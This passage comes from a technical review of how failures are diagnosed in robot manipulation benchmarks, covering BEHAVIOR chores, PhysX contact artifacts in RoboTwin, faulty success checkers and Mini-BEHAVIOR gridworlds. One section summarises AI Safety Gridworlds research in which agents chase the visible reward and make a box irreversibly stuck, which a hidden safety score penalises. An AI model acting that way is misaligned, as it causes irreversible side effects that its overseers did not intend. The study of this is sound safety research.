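A viewer can see that a grasp failed, but failures with different causes appear under the same label. Rasouli and colleagues found that in most cases the robot had no clear way to grip the object. For example, to pick up a book lying flat on a table, the robot first has to push it to the edge. If it doesn't, its plan is missing a step, and a more precise hand would not help. In other cases, the robot misjudged how far away the object was, which is a failure of perception.

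The 2025 winners traced one group of failures to the training data. Their policy often stopped before finishing a chore, which they labelled an error of order. In many demonstrations, the human operator had kept recording after completing the chore. Larchenko and colleagues cut off these "tails" in 2026 and also redefined the stages of each chore to match real steps, such as opening the fridge. On ten chores that they labelled in both years, errors of order fell from 13.0 to 6.7 episodes. The counts are fractional because an episode with several causes was split equally among those causes. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from each change.

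In a chore that involves packing books into a box, the policy sometimes picked up books before putting the box in position. A video alone would not have shown why. The team checked the policy's estimate of the current stage and found that it was correct, so the part that tracks progress was working and the part that chooses actions had not followed the estimate.

The dexterity figures from the same ten chores are easy to misread. Failures of dexterity rose slightly, from 29.8 to 32.2 episodes, which might suggest that the robot's handling of objects hadn't improved. But the success rate rose from 20% to 36%, and other failures became rarer, so more episodes reached the difficult grasps. Assuming 100 episodes per year, one can leave out those that failed for other reasons and look at the rest:

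- 2025: 29.8 / (20 + 29.8) ≈ 60% failed through dexterity
- 2026: 32.2 / (36 + 32.2) ≈ 47% failed through dexterity

By this measure, handling improved. The calculation assumes that handling would have been about as difficult in the episodes that failed for other reasons as in the rest, which may not be true. But the result agrees with the team's impression from the videos that the new policy recovered better from failed grasps.

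A robot can also fail a chore because the test differs from the training data. The team's Q-score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero in 2026. In seven of the ten new episodes, the tray of bacon was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 centimetres below its position in every training demonstration. The lower position is a plausible cause of the drop, but it can't be the only one, because the robot also scored zero in the other three.

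The cause people assign to a failure also depends on what they can change. Larchenko and colleagues concluded in 2025 that their policy's main problem was too little training. Early in training, extra practice on one or two chores had greatly raised their scores, but the main policy later caught up just by training longer. Someone watching the video can therefore attribute a missed grasp to poor dexterity, while someone planning the next experiment attributes it to insufficient training. In 2026, the team trained for longer, and its Q-score on the shared chores rose from 0.260 to 0.371. The policy had also learned from 50 additional chores and included several fixes, so longer training may explain only part of the gain.

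### Running the winning policy again

Rasouli and colleagues also reran the 2025 winner's policy, using the published model, random seeds and evaluation script. On three chores (storing food, assembling gift baskets and sorting household items), the new scores differed from the published ones by more than 27%. They suspect, though they did not test this, that the simulator is not fully deterministic and that small changes in lighting, shadows or the appearance of objects affected the policy.

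Differences of this size are common with only ten episodes per chore. If a chore has a 50% chance of success, the difference in success rate between two independent sets of ten episodes has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. He et al. provide a more direct comparison, having evaluated their own system three times from the same ten starting states. On the 50 chores from 2025, Q-scores differed by more than 0.27 on three chores between the first and second evaluations, three between the first and third, and one between the second and third. Cooking bacon, for example, scored 0.229, 0.671 and 0.443. The winning policy's scores therefore changed about as much when rerun as those of He et al.'s system.

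This doesn't identify the source of the variation. The simulator may behave differently each time, but the policies are also random, because they generate each sequence of actions from random noise. Rasouli and colleagues used the published seeds, which should have removed much of that randomness. But if the robot's hand ends up in even a slightly different position, the next image changes, and so do all later actions.

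Two tests could separate these explanations. Replaying the recorded motor commands without the policy would show whether the simulator alone produces a different outcome. Feeding the recorded images to the policy again would show whether it produces different commands.

The way a team runs the simulator may also cause failures. The organisers advised against tiled rendering, a faster method of drawing images for several episodes at once, because it introduces visual errors that a policy may never have seen in training. They also fixed a bug in the state of the lights shortly before the 2026 deadline. Larchenko and colleagues warn that if the simulator keeps running between episodes without a full reset, appliances left open and furniture moved in one episode can stay that way in the next.

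### Scores that count accidents

The Q-score depends only on the final state, so a robot can drop a plate on the way and still get full marks. Rasouli and colleagues propose two scores that account for such accidents.

The safety Q-score (sQ) gives no credit for a goal predicate if the robot dropped or mishandled a critical object, such as a plate or an electrical appliance, while achieving it. The same applies if an object that should stay upright, such as a bottle, ends up tilted by more than 30 degrees. The safety-enhanced Q-score (seQ) adds one goal for each supporting object, such as a chopping board or table. The robot meets this goal if the object isn't involved in a hazard such as a fall and stays within 10 centimetres of its original position. With N ordinary goals and M supporting objects,

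seQ = (ordinary goals met safely + supporting objects left in order) / (N + M)

In their example, a robot prepares a lunch box. The task has six ordinary goals and two supporting objects, a box and a chopping board. The robot meets four of the goals safely but knocks the board onto the floor. The first row of the table shows its scores, and the other two rows apply the formulas to made-up variations. The last column shows what seQ would have been if the robot had left both supporting objects in order.

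| What happened | Q-score | sQ | seQ | seQ with supporting objects in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four goals met, board dropped | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| The same, but one packed item was fragile and fell on the way | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| No goals met, nothing disturbed | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row shows why one can't compare seQ directly with the Q-score. Under seQ, a robot gets credit for supporting objects it never touches. On the 20 chores that Rasouli and colleagues tested, the 2025 winner's average rose from 0.256 to 0.356 when they switched from Q-score to seQ, although the robot had not become safer. The useful comparison is between the last two columns, where the winner averaged 0.356 and 0.395, so damage to supporting objects lowered its score by about 0.04. Its average sQ was 0.239, less than 0.02 below its Q-score.

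These small penalties understate the number of accidents. If dropping an object also makes the robot fail the related goal, there is no credit for that goal to deduct. While cooking bacon, the runner-up's policy averaged 4.8 accidents with the objects it had to handle, but its Q-score and sQ were both 0.057. The accident counts that Rasouli and colleagues report are more useful for explaining failures than the adjusted scores because they record what happened during the episode, and they would be more useful still with a timestamp for each accident.

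### Opening a closed gripper

In 2025, Larchenko and colleagues noticed that robots often closed the gripper on nothing and then got stuck. The demonstrations contained almost no examples of reopening it. When a human operator made a mistake, the simulation went back to the start of that step, so the data was missing the mistake and any recovery from it.

The team added a rule that opens the gripper completely if it is closed at a stage of the chore where it never closed in the demonstrations. In selected chores where missed grasps were common, this rule alone roughly doubled the success rate.

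The rule lets the robot try again but doesn't make it more precise, so many of the failures in these chores that looked like clumsiness were failures to recover. This is better evidence than a failure label, because only the rule changed, not the policy. But the team doesn't say how many chores or episodes it compared, and it chose chores where the rule was likely to help.

Trying again does not always fix a failure. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes a real robot that made pour-over coffee but often failed at two steps that involved handling the filter. When the same policy retried after a failure, it completed these steps in 14 and 8 of 100 trials. Adding a small network that took into account what the robot had just done raised this to 94 and 82. The earlier calculation about second chances assumed that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, which is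 not true of a policy that repeats the same mistake.

### Restarting just before a failure

In 2026, Larchenko and colleagues saved the state of the robot and all objects in the scene once per simulated second. They could then load any saved state into a new simulator and try something different from there.

They first used these states to collect training data. For turning on a radio, they wrote scripts that recovered from typical failures and trained a specialised policy on the results. Its success rate rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. For setting up a coffee station, a person took control at the point of failure and completed the step. Training on these recordings gave a Q-score of 0.367, compared with 0.267 without them, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

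They also turned failures into short tasks with a goal that the simulator could check, such as picking up a particular object within 15 to 30 seconds. GPT-6 Astra, using a set of programming tools and several rounds of feedback, solved every such task the team gave it, though the team doesn't say how many there were. In these cases, the robot's body and the simulator's physics allowed a recovery that the learned policy did not find.

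Researchers could also use saved states to search systematically for the decisive mistake. Suppose a robot fails a chore after two minutes. They could run the policy 20 times from each of several saved moments. If it usually succeeds from second 40 but almost never from second 45, whatever ruined the chore probably happened in those five seconds. The team does not report such an experiment. It would need many more episodes, but nobody would have to judge what a video shows.

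He and colleagues describe Behavior-Skill, a 2026 benchmark that tests 34 categories of skill separately, each from a valid state partway through a chore. It shares the advantage and the bias of ALFRED's sub-goal test, since the robot always starts from a good position. They also describe ManiUnit, another 2026 benchmark, which partly addresses this bias by shifting the robot's base and joints before each test. This shows how much a skill depends on a good starting position.

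### Replacing the policy with GPT-6 Astra

Larchenko and colleagues first tried using GPT-6 Astra as an assistant. The learned policy controlled the robot while a second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, monitored the camera feeds. When the robot stopped making progress, Sol described what to do, and Astra briefly took over.

On one chore, two monitored runs had a Q-score of 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the learned policy alone. But Astra never took control in one of the two, so an intervention can't explain that run's higher score, and chance is the most likely explanation. When He and colleagues evaluated a single system more than once on cooking bacon, its scores differed by 0.44, almost as much as the 0.50 difference here, even though each of their scores was an average over ten episodes. Had the team looked only at the scores, it might have credited the monitor for the improvement. It found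 no gain that it could attribute to the interventions and did not submit this system.

The team then let Astra control the robot for the whole episode in 14 chores where the learned policy did badly. Astra's average Q-score was 0.639, and the learned policy's was 0.108. This is a very large difference, but much more than the model changed:

- The learned policy outputs motor commands directly. Astra wrote short programs that looked at the scene and set one goal at a time, such as a position for the gripper.
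- A conventional controller carried out each goal. It corrected the movement 30 times a second and reported when the robot got stuck. The learned policy predicts a sequence of 30 actions and executes most of it before it looks again.
- Astra measured distances with depth images, while the learned policy uses colour images.
- The learned policy receives a label for the chore. Astra received the written instruction and the formal goal.
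- Both learned from human demonstrations, but Astra also practised each chore in training layouts. There it could save and restore scenes and check which goal predicates held. It kept its notes and the full record of this practice for the test.
- The simulation waited while Astra was thinking.
- If Astra stopped responding or exceeded its budget, the learned policy finished the episode.

The choice of chores also favoured Astra. The team practised 27 chores and used Astra on 14, where it had done better in trials or where the learned policy had scored about zero. Low scores selected this way tend to be partly due to bad luck, so the learned policy might do somewhat better on these chores in a new test, but this could hardly explain a gap of 53 points.

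The depth images may have been especially important. When Astra estimated positions from ordinary images, it missed objects by centimetres. Positions calculated from the simulator's depth images were off by at most about a thousandth of a millimetre in 3,598 measurements. The competition allows depth images, but no real depth camera is that accurate, so the simulator's images were almost an oracle component, like the true depth Min and colleagues gave FILM. The team believes better tools for seeing and moving mattered more than the wording of Astra's instructions. Running Astra without depth images, and then without practice, would show how much each contributed.

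Even without separating these factors, Astra's results show that installing smoke detectors is possible with this robot in this simulator. Astra completed every predicate in its tests of the chore, while the learned policy scored 0.10 and He and colleagues' system scored zero in two of its three evaluations. Faulty physics or an impossible goal therefore can't explain the low scores. Astra struggled mainly with pouring, precise placement and other movements that need fine control, and it sometimes wrongly classified a chore as finished.

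### From diagnosis to a new system

Wang and colleagues set out to improve a robot system, starting from a list of failures. They worked mainly in RoboCasa365, another household simulator, on 20 tasks that require the robot to move between work areas. A language model chose the next subtask, and a VLA carried it out. The VLA succeeded in 80% of single-skill tasks, but the whole system completed only 19 of 100 longer episodes.

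The researchers interpret this gap as evidence that something other than handling objects goes wrong in long tasks, but compounding errors could produce much of it. Their tasks have two to 15 subtasks. If each subtask succeeds 80% of the time, a task with seven subtasks would succeed 21% of the time (0.8⁷) and one with eight would succeed 17% of the time (0.8⁸). This assumes the robot can't retry a failed subtask, but the system did allow retries.

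Each of the 81 failures was attributed to the earliest error from which the robot did not recover. The robot counted as having recovered if it completed the affected subtask within its next three attempts at replanning. This is better than counting the first error of any kind, since a robot may drop a cup, pick it up again and then fail for an unrelated reason. Of the failures, 21% began with errors in planning, 26% with errors in navigation or base placement, and 53% with errors in handling objects.

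They then kept the VLA fixed and added a remedy for each problem:

- For planning, the system received summaries of demonstration videos and a searchable memory of what the cameras had seen.
- For positioning, it checked whether the target was within reach and moved the base if necessary.
- For handling, it corrected the position of the gripper just before a grasp or placement.

Success rose from 19% to 47% as they added these remedies one by one. On new starting states in the same 20 tasks, the complete system succeeded in 49% of episodes and the original in 18%. This comparison is cleaner than the one between Astra and the learned policy because the same VLA carried out the subtasks throughout, so the improvement must come from the additions. The improvement doesn't prove that every label was right, since a remedy for one problem can also help with another. For example, moving the base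 closer can make a difficult grasp easy, even in an episode where the reviewers had attributed the failure to handling.

The remedies also worked outside the simulator where the researchers had diagnosed the failures. On five BEHAVIOR-1K tasks, success rose from 14% to 37%. On two tasks with a real robot, it rose from 5 of 20 trials to 13 of 20. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time.

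## RoboTwin: failures caused by the physics engine

In one episode of the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, a simulated robot lowers a can into a basket and lets go. The can is drifting at 0.2 metres per second, with no part of the robot touching it, when its speed jumps to 22 metres per second in one 4-millisecond physics step. It flies out of the basket, and the benchmark records a failure. The BEHAVIOR studies looked for causes mainly in the robot's policy, but here the physics engine caused the failure after the policy had carried out the instruction.

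*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, with a library of 731 objects. It simulates a table, not a whole home, but its physics engine, PhysX, is from the same family as BEHAVIOR-1K's. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "contact artifact" for an event in which a contact sets an object moving although neither gravity nor the robot's touch explains the motion. The paper mainly tests LingBot-VA, which predicts future video together with the robot's actions, and HyVLA, a vision-language-action model.

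### An overlap that isn't there

Physics engines usually detect collisions with simplified shapes made of convex pieces, which have no dents or holes. A single convex piece would fill in the hollow of a basket, so RoboTwin's basket has 54 pieces. The can has 22. Chen and colleagues generated such pieces for most objects in the library "to ensure physically accurate collision models". The pieces in the basket's thin wall are small, and the one involved in the example measures 12 by 20 by 15 millimetres.

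Zhou and colleagues traced the artifact through the engine's code:

1. PhysX looks for the closest points of two nearby pieces with a method called GJK. It subtracts points on one piece from points on the other, builds a line, triangle or tetrahedron from the differences, and moves this figure step by step towards zero, which would mean contact.
2. Triangles that are almost flat lines cause numerical trouble, so the engine discards them. For a triangle with corners a, b and c, PhysX 5.3.1 does this when |ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³, with lengths in metres. Since |ab × ac| is twice the triangle's area, the rule discards every triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres, whatever its shape. Small pieces of wall produce many such triangles.
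3. Without the triangle, the search stalls and ends early. It returns points that are not the closest ones and skips the check that would have dismissed the pair as too far apart. In the example, the pieces are 21 millimetres apart, and the engine should consider only contacts within 20.
4. The engine then measures from the faces on which these points lie. One of them is on the far side of its piece, so the direction comes out reversed. The gap plus the thickness of the piece becomes an overlap, of 27.5 millimetres in this case.
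5. PhysX pushes overlapping bodies apart within a single step.

Across 99 artifacts in the can task, the median overlap was 21.5 millimetres. Removing that in one step requires a speed of

0.0215 m / 0.004 s ≈ 5.4 m/s

The can's velocity typically changed by 4.4 metres per second, which is fairly close to the result of the division. The can in the example left about three times as fast as the speed calculated from its overlap, so the division gives only the rough size of the effect.

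NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* for PhysX already describes the last step. It warns that bodies created in an overlapping state "may explode" and recommends limiting the speed at which the engine separates them. It doesn't mention overlaps that the engine reports by mistake.

To test their explanation, Zhou and colleagues ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on recorded positions. Version 5.3.1 returned all 20 false contacts they had traced. Version 5.4.0 uses a threshold of 2⁻⁴⁶, which discards only triangles smaller than about 0.06 square millimetres. When they copied just this part into 5.3.1, the code returned none of the 20 false contacts, and the depths of four genuine overlaps did not change.

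### Replaying an episode with one change

An artifact is over within a single physics step, which is too short for the cameras to record. A reviewer watching the video would see the can fly away without seeing the cause, and might well blame a clumsy release. Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote SimuGuard, which attaches to a benchmark's own evaluation script and records positions, velocities, contacts and motor commands at every step.

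SimuGuard first selects any object that has just touched something, changes its velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step, and then travels at least 4 centimetres. It then rules out motion that gravity can explain by requiring the object to move more than 1.5 times as fast as it would in free fall from the height it has dropped. After a 10-centimetre drop, the object would need to exceed about 2.1 metres per second. Finally, the tool discards cases in which the robot moved the object indirectly, such as when it pushes a basket and the bread inside moves too.

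For a flagged episode, SimuGuard rebuilds the starting scene and replays the recorded motor commands from the first step, without running the policy. It can't start from a state saved partway through, because PhysX does not restore contacts exactly and the objects soon drift by millimetres or centimetres. Saved states like those of Larchenko and colleagues are fine for trying a different action, but not for reproducing the recorded one. In one check, replays of all 96 RoboTwin failures matched their recordings bit for bit, so the physics added no randomness. Physics randomness remains a possible cause of the varying scores in BEHAVIOR.

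An unchanged replay gives the same result every time, so when a single setting is changed, any difference must come from that change. When Zhou and colleagues changed the can's mass or the solver's settings from the first step, failures without any artifact also turned into successes, presumably because these settings affect ordinary handling too. They therefore applied each change starting a tenth of a second before the artifact. The table covers LingBot-VA's 21 failures with an artifact in the can task. The speeds also include its 16 successes with an artifact.

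| Change | Failures that became successes | Median peak speed of the can |
|---|---|---|
| Separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can weighs 100 g instead of 10 g | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |

Making the can heavier raised LingBot-VA's success rate without removing the cause of the failures. In new episodes with a 100-gram can, the rate rose from 74.4% to 95.6%, which could easily have led to the wrong diagnosis that RoboTwin's can was simply too light. Zhou and colleagues also tested 300 positions of the can in the basket with no robot present, and in most of them the can overlapped the basket. PhysX threw out the light can in 91% of the 300 positions and the heavy can in 90%. Limiting the separation speed to 0.1 metres per second reduced this to zero.

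### How many failures the engine explains

Artifacts were concentrated in five tasks with thin-walled containers, including two in which the robot stacks bowls. LingBot-VA failed 44 of 260 episodes in these tasks, and 40 of the failures contained an artifact. HyVLA failed 10 of 100 episodes, and 6 of the failures contained an artifact.

The physics engine also caused failures for RoboTwin's scripted expert. This program has access to the exact position of every object, so poor vision can't explain its failures. RoboTwin runs the expert on each starting scene first and tests a policy only where the expert succeeds. In the can task, the benchmark skipped 22 scenes because the expert failed. The expert's attempt contained an artifact in 16 of them, and it succeeded in 13 of those 16 with a limit on the separation speed. The engine therefore also influenced which scenes entered the test.

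An episode can contain an artifact and fail for another reason. When Zhou and colleagues limited the separation speed of only the ejected object for just 0.3 seconds, 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 failures became successes. The other 19 were not necessarily the policy's fault, because recorded commands don't change if the can ends up in a slightly different place. Artifacts also occurred in 19 successful episodes, where some of the cans may have fallen back into the basket.

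Running new episodes in a repaired engine avoids this problem because the policy can respond to new observations. When Zhou and colleagues changed only the threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 in the released engine, and episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to zero. If the episodes were independent, a difference in success this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The evidence is weaker on the 83 starting scenes that both runs shared. Eight scenes succeeded only in the repaired engine and two only in the released one, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

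The evidence is stronger for HyVLA, which went from 269 to 290 successes in 300 episodes after the repair, while its episodes with an artifact fell from 40 to one. The repair didn't make the simulator easier in general. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 719 of 780 episodes with the repair and 721 without it.

### Four ways to score the affected episodes

Benchmark maintainers who can't repair the physics engine must still decide what to do with the flagged episodes. Zhou and colleagues compare four scores. For LingBot-VA, they start from 216 successes in 260 episodes across the five tasks, with 59 episodes flagged.

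- The reported score counts every ejection against the policy: 216 / 260 = 83.1%.
- The replay score uses the outcome of each flagged episode when SimuGuard replays it with the brief limit on the ejected object. Here, 21 failures become successes and ten successes become failures: (216 + 21 − 10) / 260 = 87.3%.
- The exclusion score drops all flagged episodes, including the 19 successful ones: (216 − 19) / (260 − 59) = 98.0%. It assumes that these episodes were no harder or easier than the others.
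- The closed-loop score comes from new episodes in which the limit stays on throughout: 87.1%. It assumes that the limit changes nothing else.

That last assumption is wrong. With the limit always on, LingBot-VA's success rate at putting various objects in a basket fell from 90% to 50%, even though artifacts had been rare in that task. The next table adds the repaired engine for comparison.

| Score on the five tasks | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
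|---|---|---|
| Reported | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Exclusion | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Closed loop with limit | 87.1% | 78.4% |
| Repaired engine, 100 new episodes | 98.0% | 94.0% |

HyVLA leads in the first two rows and LingBot-VA in the other three. Zhou and colleagues prefer the replay score as a single estimate because it keeps the policy's actions and changes very little physics. Judging by the repaired engine, however, the replay score is much too low for LingBot-VA, and exclusion gives a closer estimate for both models. One likely reason is that the false contact remains in the replay, so the can is still pushed, though more gently, and the policy can't correct for it.

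The ranking of the two models is not well established in either engine. In the repaired engine, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes and HyVLA in 94, but by the earlier sample-size formula, distinguishing true rates of 98% and 94% would take about 370 episodes per model. HyVLA succeeded in 196 of another 200 episodes in that engine, which brings its overall rate there to 96.7%. HyVLA's lead in the released engine was also doubtful, because more than a third of LingBot-VA's episodes were in the can task, its weakest of the five, while HyVLA's were spread evenly. If every task counts equally, LingBot-VA's reported score is about 85.6%. When both models ran 20 episodes per task in the released engine, they scored 89% and 90%.

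### Five models on a real robot

Results from a repaired engine should also better predict how models perform outside the simulator. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned five models for a real two-armed robot, using 100 demonstrations per task. They ran each model ten times on each of three tasks: stacking bowls, stacking blocks and placing objects in a basket.

| Model | Successes in 30 real trials | Successes in 100 episodes, released engine | Successes in 100 episodes, repaired engine |
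|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 24 | 89 | 98 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 23 | 86 | 98 |
| LingBot-VLA | 21 | 82 | 95 |
| HyVLA | 20 | 90 | 94 |
| StarVLA | 10 | 60 | 71 |

After the repair, Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, rose from 0.40 to 0.97. This increase is limited support for the repair because it depends on one model, HyVLA. The other four models already rank in the same order in the released engine as on the real robot. HyVLA ranked first in the released engine and fourth in the repaired one, each time by a single episode. Scoring it on all 300 of its episodes in the repaired engine moves it up to third and lowers the correlation to 0.87.

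The real ranking is also uncertain, because the top four models are within four successes of one another in 30 trials and another set of trials could easily reorder them. Only StarVLA's last place is clear, and both engines also rank it last. The experiment is consistent with the idea that better physics gives more realistic rankings, but five models with 30 trials each are too few to establish it.

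### A small part of most scores

Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, LingBot-VA's score rose only from 90.8% to 93.0% when Zhou and colleagues excluded the flagged episodes. Of its 190 failures, 52 contained an artifact. In its worst task, hanging up a mug, it failed 31 of 40 episodes, and only one of those failures contained an artifact.

Scores on most other benchmarks changed even less. On LIBERO, a set of tasks for a single robot arm, the VLA π0.5's score rose from 95.2% to 95.5%. On RoboCasa, which simulates kitchens, a different model's score rose from 61.7% to 62.7%. Both benchmarks use the MuJoCo engine, which removes an overlap over several steps. They had few artifacts, and no object in those artifacts moved faster than 1.6 metres per second. On RoboLab, which uses PhysX, two models gained less than half a point each. The exception was RoboDojo, another PhysX benchmark, where one model's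 score rose from 40.0% to 48.5%, but that test had only 40 episodes, seven of which contained an artifact. In a larger RoboDojo test, with 360 episodes for each of eight models, no score changed by more than a point, and the models' ranking and the correlation between their scores and real-robot results stayed the same.

Some physics errors have almost no effect on scores. In 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting states, objects are sunk up to 38 millimetres into the floor or table. MuJoCo pushes them out, and they come to rest before the robot acts. π0.5 succeeded in 96.2% of the episodes that began this way and 94.8% of the others.

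A two-point correction matters more as policies improve. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists a best published RoboTwin score of about 96%. At that level, two points would be about half of the remaining failures. A weak policy loses little to artifacts because most of the episodes they affect would have failed anyway.

The programs that decide whether an episode succeeded can distort scores by a similar amount. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, found 31 defects in RoboTwin's success checkers. Twenty make a checker accept unfinished tasks, and 11 make it reject finished ones. Many checkers test whether the policy has commanded the gripper to open, not whether the gripper has released the object. In one constructed case, the checker reported that a computer mouse was on its stand while the gripper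 still held it 21 centimetres above the stand. When Song and colleagues rescored the same episodes with repaired checkers, LingBot-VA's score fell from 93.1% to 90.0%, and the ranking of five models stayed the same.

The physics error lowered LingBot-VA's score by about two points, and checker errors raised it by about three. The two studies used separate runs, so the figures can't be added directly, but fixing only one problem could make a benchmark's total less accurate. Checker errors can also occur without detailed physics. *Faster and Better?*, a 2026 audit of benchmark bugs, lists a RoboCasa task that counts as complete at the start because the objects' source and destination are the same counter.

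### Too much physics or inaccurate physics

RoboTwin offers some support for the view that detailed physics makes failures harder to interpret. If a ready-made command had placed the can in the basket, much like the snapping grasp in Habitat 2.0, the engine could not have thrown it out. Contact physics added a cause of failure that no camera could record. This cause was found more than a year after RoboTwin 2.0 came out, using data from every physics step, exact replays and a search through the engine's code.

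The remedy was more accurate physics. A can that leaps out of a basket by itself is a physics error, and NVIDIA had already corrected the threshold in a later version of PhysX, but RoboTwin's simulator still used the older version. The repaired engine still computes every contact, and the robot still has to grasp the can and set it down. Removing contact altogether would also have prevented the artifacts, but the task would no longer have tested whether a robot can put a can in a basket.

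This second reading is better supported for the false contacts in RoboTwin, because changing one constant removed nearly all of them and didn't affect other tasks. But this repair doesn't necessarily make PhysX reliable in general. In a separate test, a heavy cube landed on a light one and the two really did overlap. PhysX shot the light cube away at 63 metres per second with either threshold. MuJoCo and Rigid IPC, a simulator that guarantees objects never intersect, handled the same scene without such an error. Zhou and colleagues also found similar false contacts in RoboDojo, which runs PhysX on a graphics card. This threshold doesn't cause those contacts, and they have not yet traced what does.

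A benchmark designer therefore takes on the engine's approximations along with its detail, and may not know about them. Exact recording can reduce this drawback of contact physics by letting the designer replay a failure step by step with one property of the world changed, which is impossible with a real robot.

### False alarms and advice to benchmarks

SimuGuard is good at finding episodes to check, but its flags can overstate the number of artifacts. In the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible. However, a reviewer found real artifacts in only 26% of flagged episodes on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo. Common false alarms on RoboLab included a rack sliding across a table and fruit that started slightly inside its plate. The reviewer also checked 200 unflagged episodes and found only one artifact.

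Publishing unchecked flags would exaggerate the problem. SimuGuard flagged 20.7% of π0.5's episodes on RoboLab, but only about a fifth of those flags were real, or roughly 4% of all episodes. The choice of episodes to exclude has little effect on the score there because π0.5 fails most of the time, but it would matter more for a strong policy.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers record the state at every physics step, so that others can replay and check any episode. Recording added 23% to the running time on LIBERO and 3% to 7% on the two benchmarks that use NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. The researchers also recommend publishing the number of episodes with an artifact next to the success rate, along with the success rate with those episodes excluded. Because some flags are false alarms, someone has to review at least a sample of them before these figures are published.

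Their third recommendation is to trace frequent artifacts to the engine and repair them there. In RoboTwin, this removes the need to choose among the four scores, since new episodes in the repaired engine give the success rate directly. However, the new scores are not comparable with older results. A model that scores 98 in the repaired engine is not necessarily better than one that scored 89 before the repair, so benchmark maintainers who adopt the repair need to rerun earlier models.

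## Mini-BEHAVIOR and Embodied Agent Interface: chores without images or motor control

Mini-BEHAVIOR and Embodied Agent Interface keep many of BEHAVIOR's chores but replace the rooms and robot arms with symbols, such as a statement that an apple is inside a closed refrigerator. This removes many causes of failure, including RoboTwin's false contacts, which can't occur without contact physics. Several causes remain, and symbols introduce some difficulties of their own.

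### The argument for simple worlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) argue for testing agents in gridworlds, which are flat worlds of cells where an agent takes discrete steps. Their worlds have at most 10 × 10 cells, and the agent can only move left, right, up or down. In their view, this simplicity makes the task easy to learn and limits confounds. They also describe the worlds as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely there is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated real setting.

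In one of these worlds, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every step. The shorter route pushes the box somewhere it can't be moved back from, while the longer route leaves it where it can. A second score, hidden from the agent, deducts five or ten points for leaving the box stuck. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms on worlds like this one, and both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score. Unlike a single combined score, the two separate scores show that the agents could do the task and failed the safety test because their reward ignored the box.

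Success in a simple world is much weaker evidence, because a harder world requires abilities that the simple one doesn't test. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) gives an example with Claude Opus 5.5. In ALFWorld, the model took eight rounds of writing code and 81 seconds to turn on a lamp while holding the right object. In another benchmark, HumanCLAW, it had to find a couch, move close enough to touch it, and sit down, but failed after 70 rounds. These are single runs of different tasks, so they only illustrate the point.

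A language model's failure in a simple world can also be misleading. Leike and colleagues made their claim about algorithms that learn each world from scratch, whereas a language model has already learned from other material and may fail a simple test because the test's format or conventions are unfamiliar.

### Mini-BEHAVIOR: a chore on a grid

*Mini-BEHAVIOR* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds 20 of the 100 original BEHAVIOR activities as gridworlds. Each activity is still defined in BDDL, BEHAVIOR's notation for starting conditions and goals. A program draws walls and doors, places furniture in the rooms, and puts objects where the starting conditions require them. It then checks that all the empty cells connect, so the agent can reach everything.

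Every cell has three levels, so one object can be on top of or under another. Furniture can cover several cells and never moves. A smaller object occupies one level of one cell, and the agent can carry it. In the easiest activity, a printer starts on the floor, switched off. The goal has two predicates, which require the printer to be on the table and switched on. The agent walks to the printer, picks it up, walks to the table, drops it there and switches it on.

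| In BEHAVIOR | In Mini-BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|
| Goal predicates with physical tests | The same kind of predicates, but "on top" means one level higher |
| Object states such as frozen, stained or soaked | Kept as true-or-false values |
| Long sequences of steps | Kept, with hundreds of actions in the hardest chores |
| Limited view of the home | Optional: the agent sees 7 × 7 cells or the whole grid |
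| Camera images | Replaced by a numerical code for the contents of each cell |
| Arm movement and grasping | Replaced by single actions such as "pick up" |
| Weight, exact shape and contact forces | Dropped |

Washing pots and pans shows how much of a chore remains without images or motor control. The agent has to find a scrub brush, turn on the sink, soak the brush, fetch soap, clean each item and put everything in the cabinet. It can still make planning mistakes, such as trying to scrub with a dry brush, although it can't drop a wet pan.

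Mini-BEHAVIOR runs at about 600 steps per second on an ordinary laptop, compared with 24 for OmniGibson in a home with 81 objects. The real difference is larger, because one step on the grid can be a complete pick-up, while one step in OmniGibson is a brief motor command. At 1,000 steps per episode, Mini-BEHAVIOR would run the 3,300 episodes from the earlier sample-size example in about an hour and a half, excluding the agent's computing time, compared with 22 machine-days in BEHAVIOR's full simulation.

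### What a failure on the grid can mean

Jin and colleagues trained agents on three chores with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each agent trained for a million steps on a 10 × 10 grid, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. When the only reward was for finishing the chore, agents occasionally installed the printer but never succeeded at putting away dishes or washing pots and pans.

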